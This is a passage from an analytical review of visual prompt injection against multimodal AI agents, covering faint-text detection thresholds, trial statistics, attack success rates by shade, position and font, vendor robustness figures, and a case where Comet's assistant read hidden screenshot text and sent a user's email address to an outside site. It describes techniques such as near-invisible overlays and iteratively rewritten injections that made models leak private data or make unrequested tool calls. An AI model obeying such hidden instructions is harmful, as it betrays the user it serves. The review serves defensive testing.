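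In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest change in pixel values that each model could detect. They hid text using ordinary transparency and in the blue-difference and red-difference colour channels, and they hid an icon in the same two channels. The table gives the smallest change, in levels out of 255, at which a model succeeded at least once.

| Model | Text, transparency | Text, blue-difference | Text, red-difference | Icon, blue-difference | Icon, red-difference |
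|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| GLM-4V | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| AutoGLM-9B | 2 | 6 | 3 | 21 | 15 |

Succeeding once is a low bar, since at the levels in the table Gemini 3 Pro extracted the blue-difference text in only 10% of trials and AutoGLM-9B in only 15%. GPT-4o recognised the blue-difference icon in 35% of trials at a difference of three levels, but needed eight levels to recognise it every time. However, in the transparency tests, each of the five larger systems read the text in every trial at the level shown.

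Those transparency results are better evidence of a gap between people and models than the main experiment is. A person could plausibly see a large heading at 2% opacity, but text one brightness level darker than a white page has a contrast of only about 0.45%, a fifth of the heading's. Even Campbell and Robson's observers, who knew what to look for, detected contrasts below 1% only in bars of the width the eye detects best. Someone reading small type on a phone would very probably miss a one-level difference.

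The colour results are similar. In the standard conversion, reducing the blue-difference value of a white pixel by three levels lowers its blue value by about five and leaves red and green at their maximum. This produces the faint yellow tint described earlier, which has a brightness contrast of about 0.16%.

Every model needed a larger change to recognise the icon than to read text in the same channel. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, read blue-difference text at a change of two levels but needed 15 to recognise the icon. This fits the idea that models read faint text well because they were trained on documents, not because they're sensitive to faint patterns in general. The evidence is limited because the experiment used only one icon, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the WeChat logo in the main text and as a QR code in the appendix. The appendix also describes the hidden text as direct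 instructions, so some thresholds may partly reflect how a model responded to an instruction.

Models could read such text well before 2026. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, hid text in images in three ways:

- at 25% opacity
- in near-black letters, with a value of 5 in each colour channel, on a black background
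- in near-white letters, with a value of 250, on a white background

The researchers asked each model to output only the instruction in the image, and counted only exact matches as successes. Most models had high reading rates with all three methods, especially with the near-black and near-white letters. The smaller models also read the text well, though they rarely acted on it.

The near-white letters have the same pixel values as black text at 2% opacity on a white page. Black text at 25% opacity on white has a contrast of about 31%, roughly 14 times as much. So the models did better with the near-white letters, which are much harder for people to see. This is probably because those letters sat on a plain colour, while the images in the dataset were mostly photographs, whose texture can make a small difference hard for a model to detect. A tester who tries faint text only on photographs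 could conclude that a model can't read it, when the same model would read it on a plain settings page.

### What 20 trials can prove

Suppose a model reads a certain text with probability p, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds 20 times in a row is p²⁰. If p is 0.86, this comes to about 0.049, or just under 5%, and it is smaller still for any lower p. A perfect score would therefore be surprising if the true rate were below about 86%. The exact limit comes from solving:

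p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861

If a model reads the hidden text in 20 of 20 trials, the lower 95% confidence bound on its true reading rate is about 86%. The 95% means that, over many experiments, bounds calculated this way will be at or below the true rate at least 95% of the time. The same calculation works for a model that never reads the text. If p is the true rate, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.139. So 0 of 20 supports a true rate of at most about 14%. A range with both an upper and a lower limit splits the 5% between the two ends, which loosens the bounds slightly to 83% and 17%.

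For imperfect scores, the calculation adds the chances of that score and every better one. Qwen3-VL-Plus's 19 of 20 at 2% opacity supports a true rate of at least about 78%, and AutoGLM-Phone's 18 of 20 supports at least about 72%.

Differences between these scores mean little on their own. If two equally good models run 20 trials each and fail twice in total, both failures fall on the same model 49% of the time, which gives scores of 20 and 18. The results at 2% opacity therefore don't show that AutoGLM-Phone reads faint text worse than GPT-4o. The colour thresholds are better evidence that it does, because AutoGLM-9B, which is the same model, needed the largest change in every colour test.

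Twenty successes are usually enough to establish a danger, since it makes little practical difference whether the model reads hidden text 86% or 99% of the time. Twenty failures are much weaker evidence of safety. If the true rate is 14% and an attacker's page reaches 1,000 agents, about 140 of them will read the text. To rule out lower rates, a defender needs many more trials without a single reading:

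| Trials, all without a reading | Highest true rate the result supports |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The same table applies to people. If three colleagues look at a screenshot and none notices the text, up to 63% of users might still notice it.

The bound is valid only if the trials are independent samples of what the tester cares about. If a provider's settings make a model give nearly the same answer every time, 20 requests with one image provide little more information than one request. Even when the answers vary, the bound applies only to that image and question. Testing 20 different texts on 20 different screenshots would support a claim about screenshots in general, as long as they resemble the ones the agent will see.

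The bound also applies to only one result at a time. Zhang and colleagues report results for 30 combinations of model and opacity, so if someone calculated a separate 95% bound for each, one or two could be wrong by chance.

### Did anyone check that people can't see it?

Zhang and colleagues describe text between 2% and 5% opacity as "strictly invisible" to people in normal viewing. They cite Campbell and Robson's 1968 experiments on striped patterns, but those experiments don't establish such a cutoff for text. Their own experiments tested only models and agents, and their ethics section states that the research involved no human subjects.

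The researchers do show two screenshots side by side, one with hidden text at 3% opacity and one without, and describe them as indistinguishable. Their judgement of their own images may well be right for that text on that screen, but it doesn't measure how many users would notice the text.

News coverage presented the claim with more certainty. *open source android ai agents could let invisible screen text run code*, a commentary by the security company GajShield, reproduces the opening of the Hacker News report of 21 July 2026, which describes the instructions as "in text no human eye will ever see" and omits the condition about normal viewing. A day later, Antipov (2026), in *Прозрачность 2% — и телефон взломан*, told Russian readers that users wouldn't notice any change on the screen. Its headline gives the figure as 2% transparency, which literally means almost solid text, but the experiment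 used 2% opacity.

Zhang and colleagues showed that six models could read the text, but they did not test whether people could see it. Neither Antipov nor GajShield's commentary mentions such a test. We can reasonably infer that users would miss small type at 2% opacity, but the inference is weaker at 5%.

Cheng and colleagues' claim that their text is nearly imperceptible has a similar weakness. It is plausible for the near-white letters but doubtful for the text at 25% opacity, since Zhang and colleagues admit that people can see even 20% overlays on close inspection.

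In a 2026 study, İncidelen and colleagues tested people and models on the same images. They divided their 300 images into five sets of 60 and gave each set to two people, who saw every image in it at both sizes. The participants wrote down whatever they could read, put separate texts on separate lines and left the answer blank if they could read nothing. They had no time limit and could sit as close to the screen as they liked.

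This study is a useful template for the second half of a human test, in which people search for text. It can't show what users notice during other work, because reading was the task. The participants' instructions suggested that an image might contain more than one text, as did the models' basic prompt, which asked for all the text phrases. The models' detailed prompt described both layers, which gave them more help than the participants had. Ten participants are too few to show much about how much people differ from one another, even though they produced 600 readings at each size.

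Most importantly, both texts in these images were meant to be legible to people. The study therefore measures a human advantage over models, whereas an attacker using faint text relies on models reading what people miss. Running the same procedure on the faint phone overlays from Zhang and colleagues could test for that.

### Text that people read and models misread

The study by İncidelen and colleagues uses lettering from Decoy Font, a typeface that Eric Lu released in 2026. Lu designed it so that models would read an outlined decoy while people could still read the shaded message underneath. The earlier comparison showed that it works when the models receive the full-size images.

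The models did pick up some of the shaded text. İncidelen and colleagues also scored how similar each answer was to the correct text, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. With the detailed prompt, Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 0.32 on the shaded text and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.27, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.006. In some cases, a model got a few letters right and filled in the rest with likely ones. Such a model might read a short, common word even though it fails on whole phrases, so a low exact-match rate doesn't prove that it can't read shaded text.

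İncidelen and colleagues point out that watermarks, stamps and archival documents also contain overlapping text, though they didn't test such documents. An agent that reads an invoice but misses the word "cancelled" stamped across it could pay a bill its user would have rejected. A solid stamp may, however, be easier for a model to read than soft shading.

Models also do worse with ordinary legible text when it arrives as an image. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 30 models the same 1,500 questions twice, once as typed text and once as a picture of the text. Another model checked the pictures against the original questions, and people reviewed the doubtful ones, so faulty pictures are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

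| Model | Correct, typed text | Correct, pictured text | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 73.9% | 71.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 71.9% | 58.2% | 13.7 |

Gemini's drop is 24 questions out of 1,500, and some of it could be chance. GPT-5.2's is about 175 questions. More parameters don't guarantee a smaller drop. MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost only 0.3 points, less than InternVL3.5-241B-A28B, which has more than 30 times as many parameters.

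These figures measure whether a model answers correctly, not whether it reads correctly. Liu, Feng and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to weak reading, and in their early tests the model that scored better on text recognition also had the smaller drop. But Ovis2.5-9B lost only 1.0 point on questions about what a picture shows, compared with 9.4 on reasoning questions and 15.7 on knowledge questions that required a picture. If misread letters were the only cause, the first score should have fallen further, unless those questions were much easier to read. Some models probably read the words but then reason less well with them.

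The early tests also varied font size and style for two small models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Both were least accurate with 9-point text. Accuracy improved up to 32 or 48 points, then levelled off or fell slightly at 64, where the text broke into more lines. Arial, Cambria and Times New Roman gave similar results. Brush Script MT, which imitates handwriting, lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a set of general knowledge questions from 68.5% to 64.5%. Its accuracy with typed text was 76.0%.

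A loss of four points is small. Qwen3-VL-8B could still answer most of the same questions when the typeface changed from Arial to imitation handwriting, so a defender shouldn't expect an unusual typeface to keep a model from reading an attacker's text. A reading test should still include unusual typefaces, because the effect may be larger for another model or for faint letters.

Rotation doesn't offer much protection either. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed printed instructions in view of a camera on a ground vehicle. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time under conditions that included motion blur and changes in distance, lighting and text rotation. A model can hardly follow an instruction it hasn't read, so the reading rate was probably at least as high. The result may not hold at every angle. To find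 out whether an agent reads text at 45 degrees, a tester should rotate both faint and solid text to that angle, because a failure on faint text alone could be due to either the rotation or the low contrast.

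## How often models obey text they find in an image

A model can read an instruction in an image correctly and still not follow it. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) printed instructions in large, legible letters on a photograph of a tiger and asked a range of models what the picture showed. One instruction was to give a greeting instead of a description, and a harder one was to pretend the tiger was another animal. Every model could report the text when Zhu asked for it. But PaliGemma, Qwen-VL, MiniGPT and the smaller Llava models, which have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, followed neither instruction. Llava-72B and Qwen-VL-Max followed only the greeting instruction, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed both.

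Zhu concludes that larger models obey more because they are better at following instructions. The evidence is thin because Zhu used only one photograph, scored each model pass or fail, and compared models that differ in training as well as size. Size also doesn't reliably predict how often newer models obey. In the tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed 77% of the commands to replace its answer, and other open models with 27 to 38 billion parameters have since obeyed more often than the leading commercial ones. The small models in Zhu's test probably ignored the text because they were bad at following instructions in general. Small models now follow instructions well, so whether the developer has trained them not to follow instructions in images matters more than size.

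### Legible text and refused requests

Balakrishnan and Mendapara tested how much legibility affects whether models obey text in an image. They rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white in twelve font sizes and counted how often four models complied. They also tried ten distortions, such as blur and rotation. The models had no other task, so the results measure how often safety training failed, not how often an agent would abandon its user's request.

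| Form of the request | Embedding distance | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 6-pixel font | 1.265 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 8-pixel font | 1.242 | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 10-pixel font | 1.192 | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 20-pixel font | 1.115 | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Typed text | – | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

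The distances come from an embedding model, which turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers so that a picture and a sentence with the same meaning get similar lists. Balakrishnan and Mendapara scaled the list for the image, u, and the list for the typed request, v, to length 1 and measured the distance between them:

d = ‖u − v‖ = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two lists. The distance d is 0 when the lists point the same way and about 1.41 when they are at right angles. As the font grew from 6 to 20 pixels, the distance fell from 1.265 to 1.115, so the cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.38.

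Across the font sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the model under attack. A correlation of −1 would mean that success fell in a straight line as distance grew. Across the distortions, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.99. A tester could therefore use an embedding model to guess which images are likely to work before paying for requests to the agent's own model.

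However, each font-size correlation uses only twelve points, one for each size. Larger print lowers the distance and makes the text easier to read, so the distance may mostly measure legibility. It also doesn't predict how often a particular model complies. At 20 pixels all four models received the same images, but Mistral-Large-3 complied with 73.8% of the requests and GPT-4o with 7.7%. Safety training is the most likely reason for that gap.

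A second experiment separated the two causes more directly. Balakrishnan and Mendapara took 50 degraded images that had failed on both GPT-4o and Claude, and adjusted their pixels to bring each image closer to its text in embedding space. With the 6-pixel images, GPT-4o's reading failures fell from 35 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28. It complied with only one request.

After small pixel changes to heavily blurred images, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 28% of the 50 requests, up from none, and its empty responses fell from 39 to 14. After such changes to images with text rotated by 90 degrees, it complied with 22%, and its refusals fell from 27 to 19. Balakrishnan and Mendapara take this as a sign that small pixel changes can weaken refusals as well as make text legible again. They may be right, but they had chosen images that failed the first time, and some of those might have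 succeeded on a second try without any changes.

A low score on this kind of test doesn't show that an agent is safe from injection. Models can recognise a request for help with a violent crime as harmful wherever it appears. But an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a file, that is harmful only because the user didn't ask for it.

### What an attack success rate depends on

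The user's request makes a large difference. If a user uploads a picture without a question, or only asks what it says, following the text in it may be a reasonable guess at what the user wants. That guess is less reasonable if the user asked for the total on an invoice. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repeat-After-Me* that many earlier experiments left out the user's prompt, kept it generic or let the attacker write it.

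The rate also depends on how exact the output has to be. In 2024, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues found that instructions in an image switched GPT-4V from the user's task to the attacker's in 15.8% of cases. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking vision-language computer agents via pop-ups*, found a much higher average rate, 86%, but the agents only had to click on a pop-up. To send money to an attacker, an agent may have to name the right tool and copy an account number without error.

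Attackers who can try repeatedly do better than those with one attempt. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 with what The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes as very strong attacks. One attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of 4.7%, the rate after n attempts would be:

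1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ

This gives about 38% for ten attempts, close to the real figure, but 99% for 100. The real figure for 100 was lower, probably because some targets were much harder than others, so further attempts on them achieved little. A defender therefore can't work out the risk from a persistent attacker by extrapolating from a single-attempt rate.

Testers also count success differently. For the same model, Anthropic reports a rate of 8.0% in its browser without added safeguards, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. This is far below Gray Swan's 63%, partly because Anthropic divides the successful attacks by all the attacks the model encountered. If one of 100 attempts against a target succeeds, the rate is 1% by Anthropic's method, but testers who count whether any attempt worked would record the target as compromised. The two tests also used different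 attacks and settings.

In a competition that Gray Swan ran on 13 models, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The rate would have been at least as high without the concealment rule. The 3% figure is also an average across email assistants, coding agents and computer-use agents, so it doesn't measure how often attacks through screenshots succeed.

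### A test with a real user task

Chen and colleagues published the most demanding test of recent models in September 2026. In each of 100 tasks, a user asks a specific question about a scanned document, and the attacker controls only the image of that document. The researchers ran the tasks with two different goals:

- **Private data.** The model's system prompt contains a fictional person's details, such as a health condition, and tells the model not to reveal them. The attack succeeds if the answer includes the particular detail the attacker wanted.
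- **Tool call.** The model has a tool that it may use only if the user's request requires it. The attack succeeds if the model calls that tool in the correct format with exactly the attacker's inputs. Describing the call or writing code for it doesn't count.

The researchers first tried earlier attacks. Three of them make pixel changes that work on one or more open models, in the hope that the changes will also work on others. Two never succeeded, and the third had a success rate of at most 10%. Such changes often fool older image classifiers, and the researchers suggest that the difference is due to the number of possible outputs. A classifier might choose among 1,000 labels, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10¹⁵⁰ different answers of 30 tokens each, and the attacker needs one of them.

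The fourth attack used plain-language instructions in the style of VPI-Bench. It never obtained private data from the three commercial models, and its tool-call rate on them was at most 18%.

In Chen and colleagues' own attack, the text in the image supplies the output the attacker wants, without trying to persuade the model to abandon the user's task. The model can reproduce that output and still answer the user's question. If the attack fails, a second AI model rewrites the text and a third scores the results, and this repeats for up to 50 rounds of 32 attempts. The researchers also kept a library of wording that had worked before.

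| Model | Tool call: plain-language instruction | Tool call: output supplied | Tool call: with library | Tool call: with repeated attempts | Private data: with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 75% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
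| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 51% | 85% | 82% |

The full attack had a success rate of at least 47% on the commercial models and at least 82% on the open ones. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, nearly all of that success came from repeated attempts. Testing them only with fixed wording would have given a rate of 6%, which might have made them seem fairly safe. Successful attacks took a median of 17 rounds on Opus 4.7 and 12 on GPT-5.5, or several hundred attempts each. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median was one round.

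The 47% is the share of tasks for which the attacker found a working image within 1,600 attempts. It doesn't mean that a user who opens one malicious document has a 47% chance of being harmed. The attacker could also see the model's responses while refining the image, and knew the user's question or a good approximation of it.

A stranger who plants text on a web page usually has neither advantage, and two other tests come closer to that case. Injections the researchers developed on Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers kept the model but moved the text to a different document with a different question, the rates were 30% and 56%. They didn't report a test that changed the model, document and question together, which would probably give lower rates.

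The way a program delivers the image may matter too. Chen and colleagues put the document in the user's message. They didn't test images returned by a tool, although many screenshot agents receive their images that way. They expect the attack to work less well in that case because developers train models to give tool results less authority.

An attack is much easier when the attacker can send text along with the image. The researchers simulated OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in a Discord channel where strangers can message it. They tried to make the assistant overwrite one of its own configuration files without posting anything else. OpenClaw's prompts warn the model not to obey outside material. Text alone succeeded in none of the tasks on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while text with an image succeeded in 90% and 100%, respectively. The researchers then got a real OpenClaw agent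 to download and run a malicious script using one image and message.

The rate on GPT-5.5 is almost twice the 47% from the document test, despite the extra warnings. One likely reason is that the stranger's message was the only request, so the model had no legitimate user task to return to. All the attacks also used the same file-writing tool, which may have made the exact output easier to get.

### What has held up since 2025

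Cao and colleagues reported in VPI-Bench that visible injections deceived computer-use agents at rates of up to 51%, and browser agents at up to 100%, on some of the platforms they tested. Chen and colleagues' much lower rates suggest that plain-language instructions no longer work as well on leading commercial models. However, Chen and colleagues had a model write new instructions in the style of VPI-Bench and tested them on single questions about documents. An agent that works through a website for many steps gives an attacker more opportunities.

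They didn't rerun the pop-up attack either, so the 86% figure applies to the agents of that time. An agent has to click windows, cookie notices and dialogs to do its job, and a model that resists text asking for an exact tool call might still click the wrong button.

The 15.8% figure from 2024 applies to a model that is long out of date. But Kimura and colleagues also concluded that a successful attack requires a model that is good at both recognizing characters and following instructions, and newer experiments support this.

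Written words in an image mislead models more effectively than pixel noise that an attacker has developed on another model. Zhu found this with Llava-Next-72B, using 500 photographs of cats and dogs. The model had to choose the breed from four options, and the text in the photograph named a wrong one.

### When the text fades

Zhu's test on pet photographs also covers faint text, because the attack could change each colour value by only a limited amount. With changes of at most 8 levels out of 255, the model gave the attacker's breed for 26.6% of the photographs when the text appeared once and 37.6% when it appeared eight times. The highest rate was 65.4% with 16 levels and 76.6% with 32. Some of these answers were ordinary mistakes, since the model got 9% of the photographs wrong without any attack. Zhu describes the text in one 8-level example as very hard to notice, but didn't test this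 on people.

Chen and colleagues tested newer models in a similar way, changing the shade behind their tool-call attack in six steps from black to a pale grey that nearly matched the page. The contrast figures below are calculated for each shade against pure white.

| Shade (0 is black, 255 is white) | Michelson contrast | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 47% | 47% | 85% |
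| 102 | 77% | 40% | 40% | 77% |
| 128 | 64% | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| 178 | 38% | 0% | 13% | 82% |
| 200 | 27% | 0% | 7% | 82% |
| 238 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

With 100 tasks in each cell, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 47% to zero is too large for chance to explain. Gemini's rates show no clear trend.

With Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, an attacker who makes the text harder for people to see also seems to make the attack less likely to work, which is reassuring. However, zero successes in 100 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Chen and colleagues also don't report whether they searched for new wording at each shade. If they reused wording that had worked at full contrast, an attacker who optimised the wording for faint text might do better.

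The test also doesn't include truly hidden text. Its lowest contrast, 8%, is about three and a half times that of black text at 2% opacity on white, and a person who looked closely could probably see it in letters of a reasonable size. Scanned paper is often slightly darker than white, which would lower the contrast. Given its steady results, Gemini 3.1 Pro could plausibly obey even fainter text, but this experiment didn't test that.

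### Did the models miss the text or ignore it?

Chen and colleagues don't report asking the models to transcribe the faded text, so we can't tell from their paper whether Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed to read it or declined to follow it. Other evidence suggests that Opus 4.7, at least, could read text at the shade where its rate first reached zero. Contrast at that shade was still 38%, which people read comfortably. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the exact tool call in 82% of tasks at the same shade, so the images still contained every character it needed. An earlier version of Opus, Opus 4.5, read a sentence at 2% opacity in all 20 of Zhang and colleagues' trials.

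This case is less certain because the model must produce an exact output. Suppose a tool call has 60 characters and the model reads each one correctly with probability q, independently of the rest. The chance that it reads them all correctly is q⁶⁰, which is about 55% if q is 0.99 but only 5% if q is 0.95. A model could therefore read faded text well enough to summarise it but nearly always fail to produce the call. Scanned documents also have specks and uneven paper, which make faint letters harder to read than on a clean phone screen.

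A third possibility is that the model reads the text but gives it little weight, much as a person skims over a pale watermark. Chen and colleagues' results for position fit this idea:

| Position of the text | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Centre | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| Left | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| Right | 7% | 6% | 45% |

Opus 4.7 almost never obeyed text in the left margin, even though text there can be as dark as text at the top. Models may have learned that a line at the top of a page, like a heading, applies to everything below it. Legibility could still play some part, because text in the centre may overlap the document's own words and text in a narrow margin may have to be smaller.

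The results for font size are harder to interpret:

| Font size in pixels | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| 10 | 9% | 13% | 76% |
| 12 | 12% | 34% | 71% |
| 14 | 19% | 35% | 88% |
| 16 | 24% | 43% | 82% |
| 20 | 32% | 42% | 65% |
| 24 | 32% | 39% | 70% |
| Fitted to one line | 47% | 47% | 85% |

In an 8-pixel font, most lowercase letters are about 4 pixels high, a height at which even good models begin to misread clean text. Reading failures could therefore explain much of the drop in obedience at the smallest sizes, particularly if the provider shrinks the image first. They are a less convincing explanation at 16 pixels, where the letters are about twice as high and Opus 4.7 still obeyed only half as often as with the fitted text.

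If Opus 4.7 merely failed to read the text, a successor with better vision might obey it. To find out whether the model failed to read the text or declined to obey it, a tester could send the same image twice for each shade and size, once with the user's ordinary question and once with a request to transcribe everything on the page. If the model transcribes the tool call perfectly but doesn't make it, it has declined. The tester should check for real tool calls in both runs, because the attack relies on the model reproducing text and a transcription request might trigger it.

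### What developers report

Developers publish injection rates for their own models, but few of these rates concern screenshots. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of the main American developers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x.

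A model that resists attacks in a coding environment may still be vulnerable as a screenshot agent. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them.

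For browsing, Anthropic has compared several older models under the same conditions. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the rates are shares of all attacks:

| Model | Model only | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
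| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. A company that builds its own agent on one of these models may not get those safeguards, so its risk could be closer to the rates in the first column. The rates don't separate attacks that reach a browser agent through a page's pixels from those that reach it through the page's text.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, describes the model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, the card reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the same calculation as for 20 trials, this result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. In Gray Swan's injection test, which isn't specific to screens, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with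 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

The more capable Claude Fable 5 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on that test, at 2.8%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to attack. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the current model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, but that test measures whether a model completes computer tasks, not whether it resists injected text. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the system card has a separate section on prompt injection in agents. Anyone deploying Fable 5.2 should use the computer-use results in that section rather than assume the Opus 5 results still apply.

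OpenAI's recent percentages cover instructions in many kinds of outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates from August 2026 of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The attacks could arrive through emails, web pages, files, code repositories or tool responses. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection, which corresponds to an attack success rate of 2.87%.

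OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither this comparison nor the GPT-6 Sol score measures how often the newer GPT-6.2 Astra obeys text in a screenshot. A team that wants to use GPT-6.2 Astra as a screenshot agent would need to ask OpenAI for a computer-use result or run its own test.

The security company PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that's true, the model has resisted a good deal of testing, but PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the claim. The benchmark's scenarios are business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, so they don't show how the model treats faint text in a screenshot. That missing evidence matters because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only commercial model in Chen and colleagues' test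 that obeyed pale text almost as often as black text.

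## Where hidden text gets into real agents

An entry point is any part of an agent's screen capture that someone other than its user or operator can change. To judge how dangerous one is, a defender needs to know who can write there, what the user sees, what the agent receives and what the agent could do next.

### Web pages in a browser assistant

Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, has an assistant that can open pages, act in the user's accounts, and answer questions about screenshots the user takes of a page. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the assistant followed instructions hidden in such screenshots. They had placed the instructions in an image on the page, as faint light blue text on a yellow background. In an example Willison describes, the user asked only who the author was, but the assistant looked up the email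 address in the user's Perplexity account and sent it to an outside website.

Anyone who can get an image onto a page could hide text in it, while the user sees only a photograph of a yellow wall with shuttered windows. Chaikin and Sahib call the text "nearly-invisible", which is plausible, but they report no colour values, tests with viewers or success rate. They explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Brave is developing its own browsing agent, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

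Comet isn't open source, so Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell whether its model read the pixels directly or a separate program extracted the words first. This matters for defence because an ordinary text filter can check extracted words before they reach the model.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. The next day, Perplexity's security team called malicious prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry", according to PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. In the same article, a Perplexity spokesperson says "This vulnerability is fixed" about a different flaw, which Brave disclosed in August. Willison noted that Brave's post didn't make clear whether Perplexity had fixed the screenshot flaw.

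Perplexity has since added defences. In December 2025 it introduced BrowseSafe, which detects injections in web pages and catches 91% of attacks, according to The Decoder. Evoke Security (2025) writes that Perplexity's announced classifiers also cover instructions in images. The 91% figure is for web-page content, so it doesn't measure how well Comet detects faint text in a picture.

Outside evidence about Comet is limited:

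- Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned in April 2025, before the browser's launch. The auditors used ordinary page text rather than images. When a user asked for a summary of a malicious page, the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the auditors' server. Perplexity's security lead says the company closed these gaps before launch.
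- *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no published safety evaluations specific to Comet.
- In June 2026, the security firm LayerX got past the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. LayerX presented its requests as part of a game. All six tools it tested leaked data, and most vendors hadn't fixed the problem by the end of the month, according to Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*.

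None of these tests repeated the screenshot attack. Comet may now resist it, but a company that wants to rely on the browser should ask Perplexity for evidence or run the test itself.

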